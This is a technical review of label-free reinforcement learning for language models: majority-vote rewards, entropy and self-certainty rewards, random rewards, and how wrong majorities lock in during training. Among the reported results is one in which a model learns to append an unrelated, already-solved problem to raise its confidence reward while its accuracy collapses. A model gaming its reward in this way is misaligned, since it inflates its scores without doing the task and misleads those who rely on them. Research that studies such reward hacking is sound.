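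TTRL did much better on multiple-choice questions when Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) reran it in *TTVS* as a baseline for their own method, with 32 rollouts per question. Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B rose from 36.4% to 48.5% on GPQA, compared with gains of 3.1 to 7.2 points on the three mathematics benchmarks. Qwen3-4B gained 16.7 points on both GPQA and AIME 2024. Gains on two other multiple-choice benchmarks were smaller. Two models gained 1.5 points each on medical exam questions, and three models gained between 1.7 and 6.4 points on elementary science questions. Majority-vote training can therefore work even when questions have few options.

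Some of the gains probably have little to do with knowledge or reasoning. Random guessing on GPQA would score 25%, but in Bai and colleagues' tests Qwen3-1.7B started at 13.1% and Llama-3.2-3B at 12.5%. Scores that far below chance suggest many rollouts ended without a readable answer. A majority-vote reward can teach a model to finish and state its answer clearly, because a rollout has to do both to match the pseudo-label.

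The mathematics results show signs of the same effect. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, so something other than difficulty was lowering its score. Its rollouts on the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the limit was 3,072. After TTRL they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy rose to 71.2%. On the hardest problems, where finishing within the limit would help less, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%. Zuo and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to a lack of prior knowledge.

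Each of these comparisons changes something besides the answer format. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on the same questions, one with the options and one without.

### Mostly right rewards from a wrong pseudo-label

The pseudo-labels can be poor even when training works. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of its rewards matched those the reference answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". A wrong rollout should get a reward of 0, and it does so even when the pseudo-label is wrong, provided its answer differs from the pseudo-label. Early in training the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of all answers, so most wrong rollouts differed from it.

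How often this happens depends on the structure of the question. The table gives three possible votes among 16 rollouts.

| Case | Votes | Who gets the reward | Right rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 6 for one wrong answer, 10 spread over other wrong answers | 6 wrong rollouts | 10 of 16 |
| Two options | 10 for the wrong option, 6 for the correct one | 10 wrong rollouts | 0 of 16 |
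| Two correct answers | 6 for one correct answer, 5 for the other, 5 scattered errors | 6 correct rollouts | 11 of 16 |

When the errors are scattered, the ten rollouts outside the majority rightly get 0. In the two-option case, every reward is wrong, because the pseudo-label matches all the wrong rollouts and none of the correct ones. When there are two correct answers, the vote selects one of them, but the five rollouts that gave the other get 0, the same reward as the five errors.

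Rewards can be mostly correct without helping a model learn. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved about 13% of AIME problems before training, so a program that gave every rollout a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time, and the model would have learned nothing from it. Zuo and colleagues report that weaker models can get more accurate rewards, which they call counterintuitive. This happens because a reward of 0 is nearly always correct when nearly all of a model's rollouts are wrong.

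When all sixteen rollouts are wrong, with six sharing one answer and the other ten scattered, rewards based on the reference answer would all be 0 and the question would have no effect on training. Majority-vote rewards give the six an advantage of +1.29 each and the other ten −0.77. Ten of the sixteen rewards are right, but the question's only effect is to make one wrong answer more probable. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this reinforcement of wrong majorities as a fundamental limitation of majority-vote rewards.

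The third case has the largest number of correct rewards, but training on it makes a correct answer less probable. Reference rewards would give all eleven correct rollouts +0.67 and the five errors −1.48. The majority-vote reward gives −0.77 to both the errors and the five rollouts with the less common correct answer.

*MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests TTRL on problems of this kind, such as reconstructing every three-dimensional structure that fits some limited evidence. It measures the recovery rate, the average share of a problem's valid answers that a model finds in a fixed number of attempts. On the structure problems, Qwen3-8B recovered 9.1% of the valid answers after TTRL, compared with 54.5% after training with correctness labels. In several of these settings, the model trained with TTRL was almost perfectly accurate but gave mostly one answer. The method with labels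 also gave extra reward for rare correct answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that training uses frequency both to discourage errors and to preserve valid alternatives. These aims conflict when an answer is rare, because vote counts can't distinguish a rare error from a rare valid answer. Their method has the model check each distinct answer several times against the problem's conditions. Answers that pass often enough receive a reward, which is larger for rarer answers. This raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate on the structure problems to 57.1%. On a mathematics benchmark with several valid answers per problem, a smaller model scored 44.3% with this method, up from 34.4% after TTRL but still below the untrained model.

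### Why wrong labels can cancel

On a single question, a majority vote can only return the answer the model already gives most often. Yet on MATH-500, TTRL raised the accuracy of a 64-rollout vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 66.4% to 85.2%, and single rollouts from the trained model also beat the original vote. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the improvement comes from how training combines questions.

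All questions share the same parameters, so an update for one question changes the answers to others. On Qwen3-1.7B, a small step along a question's own gradient changed that question's output less than twice as much as a step along another question's gradient. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, each question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. A wrong pseudo-label therefore has little influence even on its own question. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions examined, yet the update from majority-vote rewards made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76.

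What matters, then, is the sum over the batch. Let $G_{\text{ref}}$ be the update from reference rewards and $G_{\text{mv}}$ the update from majority-vote rewards on the same rollouts. Wilson and colleagues write

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{ref}} + E_\perp$$

where $E_\perp$ is at right angles to $G_{\text{ref}}$. They call $\beta$ the shrinkage. It shortens the step in the reference direction, much like a lower learning rate. They call $E_\perp$ the misdirection, because it turns the update towards something else.

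Misdirection depends on whether the errors from different questions point the same way. The sum of 100 errors of length 1 has a length of 100 if they all point the same way, but only about 10 if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel. The reference gradients have a direction in common, so in a large batch their sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of questions, while the sum of unrelated errors grows only with the square root of that number.

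For a batch of $B$ questions with a share $\varepsilon$ of wrong pseudo-labels, the squared length of the misdirection relative to the reference update is

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\, \frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2} \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical lengths of the errors and the reference gradients, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how well the errors and the gradients, respectively, align across questions. Suppose 40% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the errors are as long as the gradients, and $\rho_g = 0.02$. If the errors are unrelated across questions ($\rho_e = 0$), $R_\perp$ is 0.45 for a batch of 50 questions, 0.19 for 500 and 0.06 for 5,000. If the errors are as well aligned as the gradients ($\rho_e = 0.02$), $R_\perp$ never falls below 0.40, however large the batch.

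Random mistakes in the rewards are the simplest case. If each reference reward $r$ flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, so each expected advantage is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. With 20% of the rewards flipped, the expected update keeps its direction but has 60% of its original length.

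This result is consistent with the analysis by Wang and colleagues (2026), who prove an upper bound on a trained model's expected loss. The bound includes the average error rate of the votes, which adding more questions doesn't reduce. But the bound has to cover cases where the errors all push training in the same direction, and the result for random flips shows that training can do much better in other cases.

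### Measuring the directions

Wilson and colleagues computed both updates on the same rollouts for five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two reference updates from different sets of questions had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. To correct for this, they split the questions into two halves and computed

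$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

where $X$ compares the majority-vote update on one half with the reference update on the other, $Y$ compares two reference updates, and $Z$ compares two majority-vote updates. For Qwen3-1.7B, these values were 0.834, 0.842 and 0.831, so $c_\infty$ is about 1.00.

The estimates for all five models were between 0.997 and 1.013, with the values above 1 explained by sampling error. Their precision varies, and for Llama-3.2-3B the 95% interval goes down to 0.921, which would mean an angle of about 23 degrees between the two updates.

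The main comparison also leaves out questions on which all rollouts earned the same reference reward, including those that no rollout solved. When no rollout is correct, a majority-vote reward can only reinforce an error. Adding the omitted questions back for Qwen3-4B lowered the estimate only slightly, to 0.985, but raised the measured misdirection within the batch from 0.43 to 0.75.

Wilson and colleagues tested several other rewards on the same Qwen3-1.7B rollouts to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their structure. Some were reference rewards flipped at random. Others were flipped by a rule that marked the longest correct rollouts wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The error rates apply only to rewards of 0 or 1.

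| Reward | Wrong rewards | $c_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random flips, 10% | 9.8% | 1.003 |
| Random flips, 20% | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Random flips, 30% | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Flips by length, 10% | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Flips by length, 20% | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flips by length, 30% | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Vote weighted by the model's confidence | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Match with a randomly chosen rollout's answer | 18.9% | 0.961 |
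| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |
| Model's confidence | – | 0.902 |
| Model's confidence, adjusted for length | – | 0.969 |
| Response length alone | – | −0.415 |

The clearest evidence for the theory comes from flipping rewards. With about 20% of the rewards wrong, random flips left the direction of the update intact, while flips by length cut its cosine with the reference update to 0.29. At about 31%, the update from flips by length pointed slightly away from the reference update.

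The learned reward model's errors were at least as well aligned across questions as the length rule's, yet its update stayed close to the reference direction. Aligned errors therefore aren't always harmful, and their shared direction also matters. The results also depend on the model. Adjusted for length, the confidence reward scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 and 0.79 on the two Llama models.

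### Where reference answers still help

The two rewards produced similar updates at each step but not equally good models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B from the same starting point with each reward, using 256 questions per step, and tested both versions on MATH-500 after 20 steps. A vote over 64 rollouts scored 0.747 before training, 0.772 after training on majority votes and 0.845 after training on reference answers. Single-rollout scores rose by 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 with reference answers. Majority-vote training thus achieved about 90% of the single-rollout gain from reference answers, but only about a quarter of the gain in the vote. Much of what the model learned from majority votes was to give, in a single rollout, an answer that the vote would have found anyway.

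Some knowledge transferred between questions. Of the 66 hardest-level test problems that the original model's majority vote got wrong, majority-vote training corrected 13, or about 20%. Resampling alone would have changed about 7%. Of the 68 problems the original vote got right, only three became wrong. Almost none of these problems were in the training data, so votes on other questions must have produced most of the corrections.

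The remaining gap is harder to explain. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close it, so the noise that a larger batch removes is probably not the main cause. Errors from different steps aligned slightly, with an average cosine of 0.03 compared with 0.40 for the reference gradients, so they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would. The runs lasted only 26 steps and used a single Qwen model, and earlier research found that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

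Labels from a fresh vote also worked better than older ones. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabeled the rollouts with the majority answers of the original, untrained model. These were correct almost as often as the current model's majority answers (33% of questions, compared with 35%), but delivered only 63% of the reference update, compared with 98%. This supports TTRL's practice of holding a new vote in every round.

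Other versions of majority-vote training recovered 55% to 100% of the gain from reference rewards, according to figures Wilson and colleagues collected from earlier papers. For TTRL the figure was 109% to 111%, but TTRL had an advantage because it trained on the test questions, while the model trained with reference answers did not.

TTRL's runs on AIME 2024 also fit the theory of canceling errors poorly. The benchmark has only 30 problems, and Zuo and colleagues trained on it for 80 episodes. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the common direction of the reference gradients starts to dominate at 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model, and they expect errors to build up when training repeats the same questions. So the large gain on AIME must have some further explanation.

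### Which premises need a unique answer

Two premises of the batch argument don't require unique answers, so a translation task could satisfy both. The first is that all questions share parameters, which is true of any task. The second requires only that the reference gradients have a direction in common, which they might if careful reasoning helps on most questions.

The assumption that the two rewards are identical whenever the majority is correct does require a unique answer. In the example with two correct answers, the majority was correct, but five correct rollouts still lost their reward. Such errors might cancel if the less common correct answer differs from the majority answer in a different way on each question. But if it is usually the less conventional answer, the errors won't cancel, and training would discourage unconventional correct answers across questions.

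Two-option questions have a unique answer, but all the wrong responses agree with each other. When the majority is wrong, every 0 and 1 in the rewards is swapped. This reverses every advantage, so the question's gradient is exactly the opposite of the one from reference rewards. In a large batch, the main effect can still be a smaller update. Suppose that the reference gradients of all questions have the same size and direction, and that 30% of the majorities are wrong. The wrong majorities then cancel an equal number of right ones, and the update points the right way but is only 40% as long as it would be with reference rewards. If more than half of the majorities are wrong, the update reverses. This may partly explain why models can improve on multiple-choice benchmarks even though wrong votes are split among few options, provided the models start with enough correct majorities.

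The premise that errors point in unrelated directions can hold without a unique answer, but short mathematical answers make it much easier to satisfy. If the majority votes for 398 on one problem and 7/3 on another, training rewards two answers that have nothing in common. A model can still make related errors in mathematics, for example if it repeats the same algebra mistake on every problem in a batch.

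On an open-ended task, shared errors are much more likely, because a measure of agreement has to compare features that appear in many responses, such as wording, length or tone. Suppose a model that answers medical questions most often recommends seeing a doctor. A reward for agreement would favor that advice on every question, including those where the patient needs a specific instruction immediately. Because these errors would all push towards general caution, a larger batch would not remove them. In translation, the most common phrasing might usually be the most literal, so the reward would favor literal translations even where an idiom needs a freer one.

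Political questions could have the same problem even with only two labels. If a model leans the same way on many related claims, its majority votes will all favor that leaning, and training on them will reinforce it. Wilson and colleagues make a similar prediction about widely held misconceptions, but their measurements cover only mathematics. Researchers could test the prediction on translations that experts have already rated, by measuring whether an agreement reward errs in the same direction across texts.

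## Rewarding confidence instead of agreement

A majority-vote reward counts how many rollouts give each answer, so it needs a way to tell whether two answers are the same. A confidence reward scores each rollout by the probabilities the model computed while writing it. Because this doesn't require comparing answers, the same program can score a number, a proof or a poem.

### Entropy and self-certainty

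At step $t$ of a response, the model computes a probability $p_t(v)$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. The entropy of these probabilities measures how undecided the model is about the next token:

$$H(p_t) = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) averages the entropy over the $T$ tokens of a response and uses the negative of that average as the reward.

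Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty instead. Self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution $U$, using a standard measure of difference called the KL divergence:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{T\,|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \log\big(|\mathcal{V}|\, p_t(v)\big)$$

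Either score can replace the reward $r_i$ in GRPO's advantage formula. The table gives both scores for a single step with a four-token vocabulary, using natural logarithms.

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Confident: 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| Hesitant: 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| Torn between two: 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 2.42 |

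Both measures rank the confident distribution above the hesitant one, but they differ on the distribution split between two tokens. Self-certainty scores it highest, because the average weights every token in the vocabulary equally and the other two tokens have almost no probability. A real vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so self-certainty mostly reflects how low a probability the model assigns to tokens it would almost never write.

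### Gains in mathematics and elsewhere

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three forms of entropy minimization in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. They fine-tuned a model to lower the entropy of its own unlabeled responses, used negative entropy as a reward, and sharpened a model's probabilities during generation, without training. With the entropy reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat strong baselines trained on 60,000 labeled examples. They report that sharpening alone let a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model match or beat GPT-4o and other models of that generation on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems.

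Sharpening leaves the parameters unchanged, so it can only bring out abilities the model already has. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) interprets the gains from entropy rewards in mathematics and code the same way, and adds that these gains don't show that low entropy guarantees correct reasoning. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) was partly inspired by an earlier finding that reinforcement learning on a single example, which can't teach a model much new mathematics, can do about as well as training on thousands.

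Prabhudesai and colleagues tested the entropy reward on six models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, training them separately on five benchmarks. Scores rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. As a control, they trained the same models with a reward that only checked whether the response had the required format, and the entropy reward beat it in 25 of the 30. Averaged over the six models, the entropy reward added 5.0 points on MATH-500 and the format reward added 1.9. On GPQA, the only benchmark outside mathematics, the gains were 8.4 and 5.6 points, so learning to present an answer properly could explain about two-thirds of the entropy reward's gain there. On every benchmark except GSM8K, the team trained and tested the models on the same problems.

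Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and compared three rewards: self-certainty, agreement with reference answers, and agreement with the majority vote. The table shows scores in percent.

| Test | Before training | Reference reward | Majority-vote reward | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
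| MATH-500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 37.7 | 40.3 | 39.8 | 37.9 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions) | 3.7 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 7.1 |

Self-certainty did slightly worse than reference rewards on mathematics and much better on the two programming tests. In larger models, the two methods scored about the same on LiveCodeBench, with self-certainty at 19.0% and reference rewards at 20.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 30.0% and 29.6% for Qwen2.5-14B. Part of the small model's gain came from learning to answer at all. On one problem shown in the paper, the model was still returning the empty code template at step 20 of training, but it wrote a correct program by step 40.

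AlpacaEval is the only test of open-ended writing in these studies. GPT-4.1 judges the responses, and the score is a length-adjusted win rate. Self-certainty nearly doubled the 3B model's score, but so did a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems, which can't have taught it to give good advice. Both gains probably come from learning to follow instructions in a chat. Self-certainty had a clearer lead over the correct-answer reward in larger models, with Qwen2.5-7B scoring 12.8% against 8.5%. These models trained only on mathematics, so the results show that such training can improve open-ended responses, but they don't test confidence as a reward for writing them.

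### When confidence is a useful reward

Prabhudesai and colleagues present entropy as a more general reward than voting, which they note cannot handle long free-form responses. They are formally right that entropy needs no unique answer. For example, two rollouts on the equation with roots 2 and 3 might share the same reasoning until the model chooses 2 with probability 0.6 or 3 with probability 0.4. The entropy at that step is 0.67 whichever root the model writes. If one response ends there with 2 and the other with 3, they get the same reward, whereas a majority vote would reward at most one of them.

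But a reward is only worth maximizing if it favors better responses. Suppose a small training step multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is its confidence and $\eta$ is a small number, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. This ignores the influence of other questions. If a share $p$ of the responses to a question is correct, that share changes at the rate

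$$\frac{dp}{d\eta} = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar{u}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{u}_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where the two bars are the average confidence of correct and of wrong responses. Training helps if the correct responses are more confident on average, and the same step does harm if the wrong ones are. The correct responses don't have to agree with each other.

The two averages have to come from the same question, because GRPO never compares responses to different questions. Zhao and colleagues motivate their reward by noting that models are less confident on difficult problems, but that is a difference between questions. They also found that correct responses to MATH-500 had higher self-certainty than wrong ones, and that training with Intuitor produced the clearest separation. However, they pooled responses to all the problems, so part of the separation may only reflect the difference between easy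 and hard problems. The gradient comparison by Wilson and colleagues is more direct evidence for mathematics, at least on Qwen models.

The link between confidence and accuracy also depends on which part of the response one measures. Prabhudesai and colleagues found it strongest near the end and weak at the beginning. Confidence in the tokens of the final answer alone predicted accuracy poorly, perhaps because the model only has to copy a result that its reasoning has already reached.

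For advice or fiction, a rating of quality has to replace correctness, and confidence helps only if better responses to the same request are also more confident. There is good reason to doubt that they are, because high average confidence in prose mostly means that the wording is predictable. In a letter of condolence, "I am so sorry for your loss" scores well because each word is easy to predict from the ones before it. A sentence about how the dead woman used to cheat at cards would mean more to her family, but few of its words are predictable. Similarly, telling someone to weigh the pros and cons of quitting a job is of little help, but that advice is more probable than a remark about the pension payment they would lose by leaving before March.

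Confidence could still help with the factual parts of advice, such as a legal deadline, if the model is more confident about deadlines it has seen often. But it would also be confident about common misconceptions for the same reason.

Models can also raise their confidence with text that has nothing to do with the question. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a fixed copy of the original model. After about 100 steps, the model being trained had learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its reward, but its accuracy collapsed. Computing self-certainty with the latest version of the model being trained prevented this. The researchers still acknowledge that self-certainty provides "no guarantee that the model's preference reflects true correctness".

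### Rewards without information

Scores can rise even when the reward has nothing to do with the response. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for reference rewards. Shao and colleagues also tried several other rewards:

| A rollout earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
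|---|---|
| It matches the reference answer | 29.1 |
| It matches the majority answer | 27.1 |
| It matches an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss says so | 21.4 |
| It puts its answer in a box | 13.8 |

Majority voting gained 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than a reward decided by coin toss did. The gain is therefore weaker evidence that agreement identifies correct answers than it would seem without that comparison.

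Random rewards should cancel out, since a rollout is as likely to gain as to lose from them. *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect they still have to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one round. If the limit is 20%, a token with probability 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, and a lower limit of 0.72, which it can reach. Clipping therefore cuts off only the pushes that make this token less likely, and on balance it becomes more likely. A token with probability 0.1 can reach both of its limits, 0.08 and 0.12. Training on random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

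Qwen often reasons by writing program code, which happens to help in mathematics. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* notes that training with spurious rewards raised the share of such responses from about 65% to over 90%. Accuracy rose along with it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favor another explanation, that Qwen had memorized benchmark answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which used training data presumed to be new to Qwen2.5-Math, concludes that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy.

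If so, a random reward is not a neutral control for a confidence reward, because both can work by sharpening what the model already prefers. A confidence reward would have to outperform a random one to show that confidence tracks correctness. When Prabhudesai and colleagues ran this comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average over their five benchmarks rose from 50.2% to 52.8% with random rewards and to 57.7% with entropy. Random rewards reproduced about a third of entropy's gain, as did the format reward. Majority voting reached 55.9% and self-certainty 55.5%. Entropy's lead over voting comes entirely from AIME, the smallest of the five benchmarks.

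Results on models other than Qwen are easier to interpret. On OLMo2-7B, Shao and colleagues saw clear gains only from reference answers. Zhao and colleagues trained an OLMo2 model with self-certainty, and its accuracy on MATH rose from 30.2% to 37.2%, almost the same as with reference rewards (37.4%). This is stronger evidence for confidence rewards than a larger gain on Qwen. Likewise, TTRL's gain on MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B is stronger evidence for majority-vote rewards than its larger gain with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

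### A test on programming problems

A programming problem usually has many correct programs, and there is no easy way to tell whether two of them do the same thing. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore left majority voting out of *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* and tested four confidence rewards: self-certainty, entropy, the average log-probability of the tokens in the response, and the gap between the two most likely tokens at each step. They compared these with a reward for passing tests, which accepts any program that gives the right outputs.

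The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 problems. With the entropy reward, the model peaked at 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 steps, above the 15.4% that the test-based reward reached at step 100. Scores under all four confidence rewards then stalled or fell, with self-certainty down to 9.3% by step 200. By step 100, responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer, too short for the reasoning that hard problems need. An appendix describes runs in which three of the rewards instead pushed responses towards the maximum length, so the effect on length is less consistent than the main text suggests.

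Training with self-certainty made the model more confident in both right and wrong programs, and the gap between them was smaller than after test-based training. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite on MATH-500. The difference may arise partly because many programs can solve the same problem, so a model that is unsure which of two good approaches to use loses reward even though either would work. But math problems can also be solved in more than one way, and the two studies used different models and lengths of training, so we can't tell from them whether unique answers caused the difference.

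Jin and colleagues also tried confidence as a warm-up. A model trained with self-certainty for 50 steps and then with test-based rewards reached 15.1%, no better than one trained with tests from the start. Zhao and colleagues had more success in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-3B reached 67.2% on MATH-500 after one pass through the data with self-certainty and one with reference rewards, compared with 64.4% after two passes with reference rewards.

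Random rewards did about as well as confidence rewards on programming problems. When Jin and colleagues retrained the 1.5B model with a longer response limit, it scored 15.2% with random rewards, 14.5% with the best confidence reward and 18.5% with the test-based reward. On a 7B model specialized in code, random and confidence rewards again gave similar results, and both did worse than the test-based reward.

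Qwen3-4B was the exception. It solved 41.5% of one set of LiveCodeBench problems when trained with self-certainty, compared with 34.6% with test-based rewards, and it kept that lead until training ended at step 105. On a set of newer problems, the two rewards gave similar results (26.3% and 26.5%). Jin and colleagues suggest that confidence rewards work once a model is capable enough. The 7B model didn't benefit despite being larger, but it is also older. The researchers ran no random control on Qwen3-4B.

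## When training reinforces a wrong majority

Each round of majority-vote training rewards the model's most common answer, which makes that answer more likely to win the next vote. If the answer is wrong, each round reinforces the error.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how fast this can happen. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They use an objective with two parts: the expected reward, minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the current model. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer before a round. A round that fully maximizes the objective changes it to

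$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Fully maximizing the objective in each round multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the probability of the most common answer. With $\beta = 1$, a wrong answer that starts at 40% reaches 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. Real gradient steps fall short of the maximum, so they need more rounds.

He and colleagues conclude that if the majority answer never changes and every round makes it more probable, its probability approaches 1. Responses that end in this answer keep their relative probabilities, while the probabilities of all other responses approach 0. The result is the original model restricted to its most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

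The paper extends this analysis to confidence and entropy rewards. It concludes that all such label-free signals converge toward sharpening the model's initial distribution, making its likely responses even likelier. In one test, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, using an entropy reward. The model's most likely response went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident, but its most likely response stayed right or stayed wrong.

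### Why a weak majority gets a strong push

GRPO's advantage formula makes the loop more dangerous when the vote is close. If a share $f$ of the rollouts earns the reward, each of them gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, which is 1.73 at $f = 0.25$ and about a fifth of that, 0.33, at $f = 0.9$. This is useful with reference rewards, because it strongly reinforces correct answers that the model rarely finds, but with majority votes a small $f$ usually means that the vote is unreliable. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, blame this amplification for models that settle too early on wrong answers. Removing the division by the standard deviation wouldn't solve the problem, since the advantages would still be 0.75 and 0.1.

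When a large majority of rollouts share a wrong answer, training does more harm by penalizing the rollouts that lose the vote than by rewarding the majority. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example with 32 rollouts, of which 18 share a wrong answer, ten are correct and four have other wrong answers. Majority voting gives each of the 18 an advantage of +0.88 and each of the ten correct rollouts −1.13, whereas reference rewards would have given the correct ones +1.48.

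### The race between the two leading answers

The calculation by He and colleagues assumes that the same answer wins every vote. But when two answers are close in probability, the runner-up can win a few early votes through sampling noise, and the resulting rewards can then make it the leading answer. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derive the probability that this happens. They study lock-in, where training has concentrated nearly all of a question's probability on one answer, and set the threshold at 95%.

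They begin with a simplified model in which every answer has its own adjustable score, called a logit. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Let $\zeta_0$ be the initial gap between the leader and the runner-up. On average the votes widen this gap, but each vote also moves it at random. For small training steps, the probability that the runner-up wins is approximately

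$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx \Phi^c\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar{\sigma}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^c(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$, $\eta$ is the effective size of a training step, and $\bar{\sigma}$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. The runner-up wins if random variation in the votes favors it by more than its initial deficit. Its chance of winning is 50% with no deficit, 16% with a deficit of one standard deviation of the noise, and about 2% with a deficit of two. Early noise matters most because the rewards then amplify any lead it creates.

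Smaller training steps and votes over more rollouts both reduce noise, so the answer that starts with the most votes wins more often. This helps on questions where that answer is correct and hurts where only the runner-up is correct.

In a real network, the answers share parameters, so an update to one answer's logit also moves the others. The answers behind the two leaders lose probability during training, and they pull down whichever leader the parameters tie them to more closely. Hwang and colleagues account for this by adding a shift $B$ to the gap:

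$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx \Phi^c\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0 + B}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar{\sigma}_K}\right)$$

where $\bar{\sigma}_K$ is the noise after the same correction. They compute $B$ before training, from the initial logits and from how strongly each answer's update moves the others. The shift can be large enough to make the runner-up the more likely winner. Without it, the formula fits the outcomes only if one pretends that the steps were 12 to 40 times larger than they were.

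The team tested these predictions on ten-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, using 500 questions for each of three models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. In most runs, the team trained on one question until a letter reached 95%. It scored the predictions by mean squared error, where lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the formula with the shift scored 0.146 and the formula without it scored 0.243. A step-by-step simulation of training, whose predictions the team had fixed in advance, scored 0.144. These scores cover only runs whose outcome was in real doubt and in which no third answer was likely to catch up.

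Lock-in was also permanent in these experiments. Hwang and colleagues continued training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and none of the 1,792 locked-in answers later changed. For 113 of the 500 questions given to Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most common answer was wrong and the second most common was correct, so chance in the early votes could have determined which answer locked in.

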